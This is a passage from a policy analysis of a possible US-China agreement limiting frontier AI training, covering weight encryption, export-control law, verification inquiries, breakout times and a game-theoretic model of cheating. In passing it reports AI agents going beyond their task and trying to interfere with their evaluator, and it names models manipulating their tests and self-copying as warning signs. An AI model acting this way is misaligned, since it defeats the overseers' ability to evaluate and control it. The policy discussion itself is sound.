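Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Khawam observes that they then lose control of the model. The encryption rule therefore couldn't cover models that are already public, and it would end open release of new models above the threshold. This is probably the strongest objection to the rule.

Open weights have advantages. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they benefit companies across the economy, partly by lowering costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and keep it even if the developer or its government later wants to withdraw it. Outside researchers can also study it. Both studies of hidden leaks used models with public weights and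 would have been much harder without them.

A public model already gives an importing country privacy, permanent access and the ability to retrain the model. An encrypted export has to be considerably more capable than public models to be worth its restrictions.

The rule would burden Chinese laboratories more than American ones, because the Chinese laboratories publish the best open models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later the model led open models on an independent index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Alibaba, however, kept the weights of its new Qwen4-Max private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

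Moonshot also tried to reduce the danger by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filtering lowered the score much less than general progress had raised it. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

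Negotiators could soften the rule by basing the threshold on dangerous abilities instead of size, so that developers could still publish a large but harmless model. They could also allow open release after a delay, once governments had prepared defences against what the model can do. Petrie and colleagues give a reason to set a compute threshold cautiously, which is that people can improve or combine models after release, though the gain is probably no greater than that from a tenfold increase in training compute. If states consider models dangerous from 10²⁶ FLOP, they might therefore require encryption from 10²⁵ FLOP.

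### US law on weights and remote access

The United States briefly had a rule on exporting weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced it on 13 January 2025. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes controls on advanced chips and on "certain closed" model weights. The rule did not cover public weights, but a treaty that required encryption would have to forbid publishing the weights of models above the threshold.

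The rule also contained an early form of controlled deployment. According to Petrie and colleagues, it set conditions for approved data centres that ran controlled models in a middle tier of countries. One condition was that users could reach the weights only through a "narrow, well-defined API" (a fixed interface for programs), so that even staff with physical access could not steal them. BIS gave companies a year to meet some of the security conditions.

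They never had to, because the new administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Most of the rule's requirements were to apply from 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

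#### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic raised a different legal question by treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never done this before. The directive also treated answering a foreigner's questions over the internet as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

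Harvard Law Review finds the department's theory weak. Someone who hands over weights has probably released the technology, but a user who types a question sees neither the weights nor the code. The same regulations let companies give foreigners in the United States a finished program without treating it as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. This weakens a reply the department might make, that distillation makes access as good as release. A customer sued over the directive. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power.

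#### The November 2026 rule

In November, BIS addressed remote access again, this time with a rule on chips. BIS (2026) said the rule, which took effect on 19 November, would stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to the physical chips, so it doesn't depend on whether remote use is itself an export.

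"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At the rate used in earlier examples, that many would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

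The same rule formally deleted the export category for model weights. US law now has a detailed rule about who may rent the chips but no specific rule for the weights, although BIS can still send a company an individual directive, as it did in June.

A state that joined an agreement on encrypted weights would need a new law that distinguishes between acts that older rules treat alike. Sending an encrypted file abroad is fairly harmless, but sending its key to an unapproved chip amounts to giving the model away, so the law should control the key most strictly. The United States would also have to reconcile the agreement with its chip policy, because China could run an American model on approved chips only if the United States licensed those chips for sale to China or accepted Chinese chips that both sides had examined.

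## What to do when a check fails and why parties would stay in

A failed check usually starts an inquiry. If trusted machines repeat a stretch of training and get a different hash, the company may have trained a forbidden model, or a technician may have replaced a broken chip with one of another type. The verifier has to find out which, and the states have to agree on a response, before a cheater could gain a significant advantage.

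### From an anomaly to a finding

Suppose a power meter picks up the rhythm of a large training run at a site with 100,000 chips, on a day when the operator has declared only inference. The inquiry could go as follows:

1. The verifier checks its own meter and asks the operator what the chips were doing. From then on, the operator must preserve all records.
2. The verifier asks for data that would be hard to invent at short notice, such as the stored traffic behind the hashes from the network taps, and repeats a sample of the declared work.
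3. If doubts remain, inspectors visit the site, compare serial numbers with the registry and examine what is in the chips' memory.
4. The treaty's technical body issues a finding on whether there was a violation, how large it was and how sure it is.
5. The states decide on a response.

An operator can wipe a chip in seconds, so the agreement should treat missing records as a violation unless the operator can show that an accident destroyed them.

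A finding of cheating also needs more than one kind of evidence. Suppose the monitored sites together produce one false alarm a day, while real violations happen once a year. Any single alarm has less than a 0.3 percent chance of being real. Suppose also that a separate check fails at 90 percent of cheating sites and 1 percent of honest ones. If the suspected site fails that check too, the chance that it cheated rises to about 20 percent. If it fails another check of the same quality, the chance rises to about 96 percent. This works only if the checks are independent. Three readings from the same meter would add much less, because one fault could explain them all.

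Under the MIRI draft, a state notified of another state's concern has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues chose five because digital developments spread quickly. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

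Once the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the complaining state must both accept the inspectors, and no state has to allow more than 20 of these visits a year.

### Who decides, and what they can impose

The Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it within 12 hours. This rule would suit an AI agreement better, though states might still not request inspections. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

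The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto by giving both states everything the technical body collects, so each can reach its own conclusion. A state that blocked an inspection would also make its rival more suspicious.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on the forbidden project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centres. States must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. A state that takes a Protective Action has to announce what it is targeting and when it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression.

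A nuclear power under attack would be unlikely to keep that promise. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including a cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Between the United States and China, the believable penalties are probably closer inspection, loss of hardware and trade restrictions.

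These penalties have to be severe where detection is unlikely. If a state has a 20 percent chance of being caught with 10,000 hidden chips, the penalty must be the loss of those chips and more than 40,000 others, or the state still gains on average by hiding them. With a 90 percent chance of detection, losing the hidden chips and just over 1,100 others would be enough.

A state could also leave the agreement before anyone punished it. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The state would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A small state might comply under pressure, but it is hard to see how anyone would force the United States or China to.

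#### Disputes under Plan A

AI Futures Project's Plan A has less procedure and a more drastic final penalty. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and the other countries could verify what those companies were doing. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since signing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, describes two ways to do this. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's chips. Alternatively, the data centres could be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

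*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay, objects that the plan offers almost no responses between ordinary discussion and this destruction. It cites a scene from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The essay argues that states sign agreements largely to replace this kind of contest with rules, and that neither government would put so much of its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disagreements.

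One of the plan's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present, even if governments settled each case as it came up. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep states from signing. States have no equivalent of missile-warning radar to show that an AI project has become dangerous, so one might trigger the destruction by mistake or to gain some unrelated advantage.

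The criticism is fair, but a written procedure would help with some disputes more than others. Inspectors can settle whether a company trained a model above the cap, but deciding whether a new training method is too dangerous to allow takes judgement. If the United States and China disagree about that, a council that needs their consensus will end up bargaining too. Negotiators could reduce the damage by agreeing on interim rules, such as putting a disputed method on hold for 90 days while experts from both sides test it.

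### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to gain something that matters after it starts to cheat. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. They wanted enough time to detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out.

For a training run, the calculation is:

breakout time (seconds) = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

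The table uses 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second for each chip.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

Monthly reports are therefore too infrequent for a large known site. With 100,000 chips, an operator could finish ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP between reports. Even the MIRI draft's deadlines are too long. The draft allows five days for an explanation and one for access, and in those six days the operator could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the draft's cap, not counting the time the Council takes to decide.

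The parties could restrict the site while the inquiry is open. If the operator had to disconnect the fast cables between racks within an hour of a serious alarm, ordinary large-scale training would stop but most text services could continue. Reinforcement learning would be harder to stop this way, so the verifier might have to idle the suspected chips. At 2025 prices, and assuming that chips last five years, idling 100,000 H100s for six days would waste about $10 million of hardware, plus the lost income. The parties could share that cost if the alarm turned out to be false.

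For a small hidden site, whether anyone finds it matters more than how fast the inquiry moves. A site with 1,000 chips would need 289 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would not stand out in satellite images, and if only a few people knew about it, they would be unlikely to report it. A hidden site with nearly 10,000 chips, about the largest that satellites might miss, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

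Breakout times also shrink as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the 289 days become 96 after one year and 32 after two. But besides reaching the FLOP total, the cheating party has to test the model and put it to use. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP also gives little advantage if the rival already has much stronger models.

#### Whether to keep the chips

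Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen breakout time the most. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need for superintelligence. They instead let the chips keep running under inspection so that people can keep using existing AI, and they accept that this leaves less time to stop a state that openly breaks the agreement.

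Plan A would let both countries keep adding chips, which would shorten breakout time every year. The threat to destroy the new capacity is supposed to offset this. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's contributors, calls a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the threat could cause the breakdown it is meant to discourage. Each side's nuclear forces can survive an attack and strike back, so neither has to fire first. Exposed data centres could not survive an attack, so in a crisis each side might rush to seize or destroy the other's before losing its own. Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. The first objection seems strong, especially if a false alarm could start the crisis.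 Slowing the growth in the number of chips would be a less dramatic way to keep breakout time from shrinking.

### When keeping the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of whether a state would gain by cheating. The two players are major powers or blocs, and each either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. If one detects the other cheating, both abandon the limits and race.

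Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth U. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI or a war between the racing powers. The probability that a race ends in catastrophe is d. If it does not, the side that cheated first wins with probability w. So:

expected value of cheating = U × (1 − d) × w

Neither side gains by cheating as long as the product of three numbers is less than 1: the first cheater's chance of winning, the value of winning relative to the agreement, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe. In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that states value winning at no more than 1.5 times the agreement and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Neither side then gains by cheating unless the first to cheat has at least a 74 percent chance of winning.

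They chose 1.5 as a compromise value for winning. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it at 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. For the 10 percent risk, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent or more. They expect the risk to be higher in an uncontrolled race, because the survey figure allows for the possibility that states cooperate.

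The result is sensitive to both assumptions. The table gives the chance of winning above which a state would do better to cheat.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe 5% | Risk 10% | Risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Good verification lowers a cheating state's chance of winning, because the other state finds out early and starts racing too. If the two are equally matched, instant detection still leaves that chance at about 50 percent. Therefore, no verification system could stabilise the agreement in the bottom row, where both states would rather race on equal terms.

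At the other extreme, cheating never pays if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/U, which is one-third when winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U. The two agree only when U is 2.)

#### When states disagree about the risk

Aarne and Petrie use the same values for both players, but real governments may estimate the risk of catastrophe very differently. Suppose two states both value winning at 1.5, and whichever cheats first has a 70 percent chance of winning. State A puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent, so it expects only 0.74 from cheating and prefers the agreement. State B puts the risk at 2 percent, so it expects 1.03 from cheating, slightly more than from complying.

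State A's caution is then not enough to keep it in the agreement. If A complies while B cheats, A's expected payoff is only 0.32. A does better to cheat first unless it thinks B is at least 61 percent likely to comply. B's lack of worry can therefore lead A to cheat too, even though A is worried.

The verification system has to satisfy the state that fears AI least. In this example, faster checks that cut a cheating state's chance of winning from 70 to 65 percent would be enough, because B's expected payoff from cheating would then be 0.96. Shared evidence about the danger could have the same effect by raising B's estimate of the risk.

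President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi has said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Public remarks are poor evidence of what a government privately believes. But a government that saw no risk from AI, and valued winning twice as much as the agreement, would want to cheat whenever its chance of winning was better than even.

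#### What the model leaves out

In the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as destruction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent limit in their main example would fall to 68 percent, making cheating somewhat more tempting.

They also assume that the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects a violation. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection or run a small forbidden experiment, and the other might impose sanctions but stay in the agreement. Sanctions make cheating less attractive. A state that wanted to repair trust could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. But finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder how many others there were.

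The type of agreement also affects what happens when a state cheats. If states only verify compliance, each keeps plenty of unrestricted chips and can respond quickly to cheating, but the agreement's collapse could set off a very fast race. If locks on the chips enforce the rules, a state that gets around them could pull ahead while its rival's chips stay locked. A software flaw might let it unlock thousands of chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think this risk could make states less willing to accept locks.

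The same calculation applies to joining. Under the main example's assumptions, a leading state with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect a payoff of 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. The trailing state could persuade it to join with concessions worth a little over 8 percent of the agreement's value. The leader might join without concessions if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent.

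### Bargaining between the United States and China

China is behind in AI, so an agreement that froze current positions would be worth less to it than to the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

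In the model's terms, throttling would lower China's chance of winning a race, which makes an agreement more attractive. But if throttling relied on withholding American chips, the threat would be only as strong as China's need for them. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was building its own chip industry. He added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, AsiaOne reported.

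*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel enough pressure to accept very intrusive inspections. It puts the American lead in model quality at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A Plan A contributor replied, agreeing that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but adding that the United States would then have more. An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach while neither government is confident of winning.

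Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement can work without trust or shared values. Wagman, who once headed Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, would limit it to disasters that neither government wants, such as losing control of AI systems that can copy themselves. The two sides would agree in advance on warning signs rather than a permanent speed limit. These signs would include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in compute. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, specified work would slow or stop. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable enough and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

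This requires less of the two governments than a low training cap would, but they could easily disagree about whether a warning sign had appeared. Two outside analyses of Anthropic's research this autumn reached very different figures for how much of its recent acceleration was due to AI, even though the company was cooperating. Rival governments would need to agree on how to measure the warning sign before agreeing on the trigger.

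Chinese and American researchers have begun working on such questions together. On 24 November, Shih and 11 colleagues published a paper with the Safe AI Forum that describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They present verification as a way to expand cooperation on risks that cross borders, and say that practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Such joint research could start before the governments agree on any limit.

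#### Opponents of a slowdown

Some critics think no slowdown agreement is workable on the terms its supporters describe. Friedman accepts that cooperation with China is possible and that large data centres are fairly easy to observe, but says that Plan A assumes away the political conflicts, for instance by expecting worldwide participation to be "surprisingly easy". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly argues that any voting rule for settling disputes that satisfied one of the two powers would tend to be unacceptable to the other, and that neither would want to give smaller countries the deciding vote.

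Others oppose slowing down even if it could work. Bessent has said American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view will see a shared limit as a loss of protection.

Another objection is that AI companies want rules that suit them. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Wagman calls scepticism reasonable when the companies leading a race ask for it to slow, but thinks recent events have made the safety concerns much harder to dismiss. In one of these events, OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

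The charge applies best to expensive testing and licensing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A cap on the largest training runs mainly restricts the companies with the most chips, though it could also protect their lead by stopping newcomers from catching up. Employees as well as executives have called for action. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

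### The diplomacy of 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed, as first steps, to hold a dialogue between their countries on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

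The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of good practice for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

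The incident channel could one day carry the queries that begin an inquiry. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, two days before the meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The presidents' understanding that humans should make major military decisions is just as vague. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported in late November that neither side had explained how it would work.

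Other governments have put more in writing, but without the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta did not sign either.

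UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November and asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The request is not binding, and it conflicts with the position Trump took in Shenzhen four days earlier.

Chips remain the main point of conflict between Washington and Beijing. The United States tightened rules on remote access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new curbs would test a fragile détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
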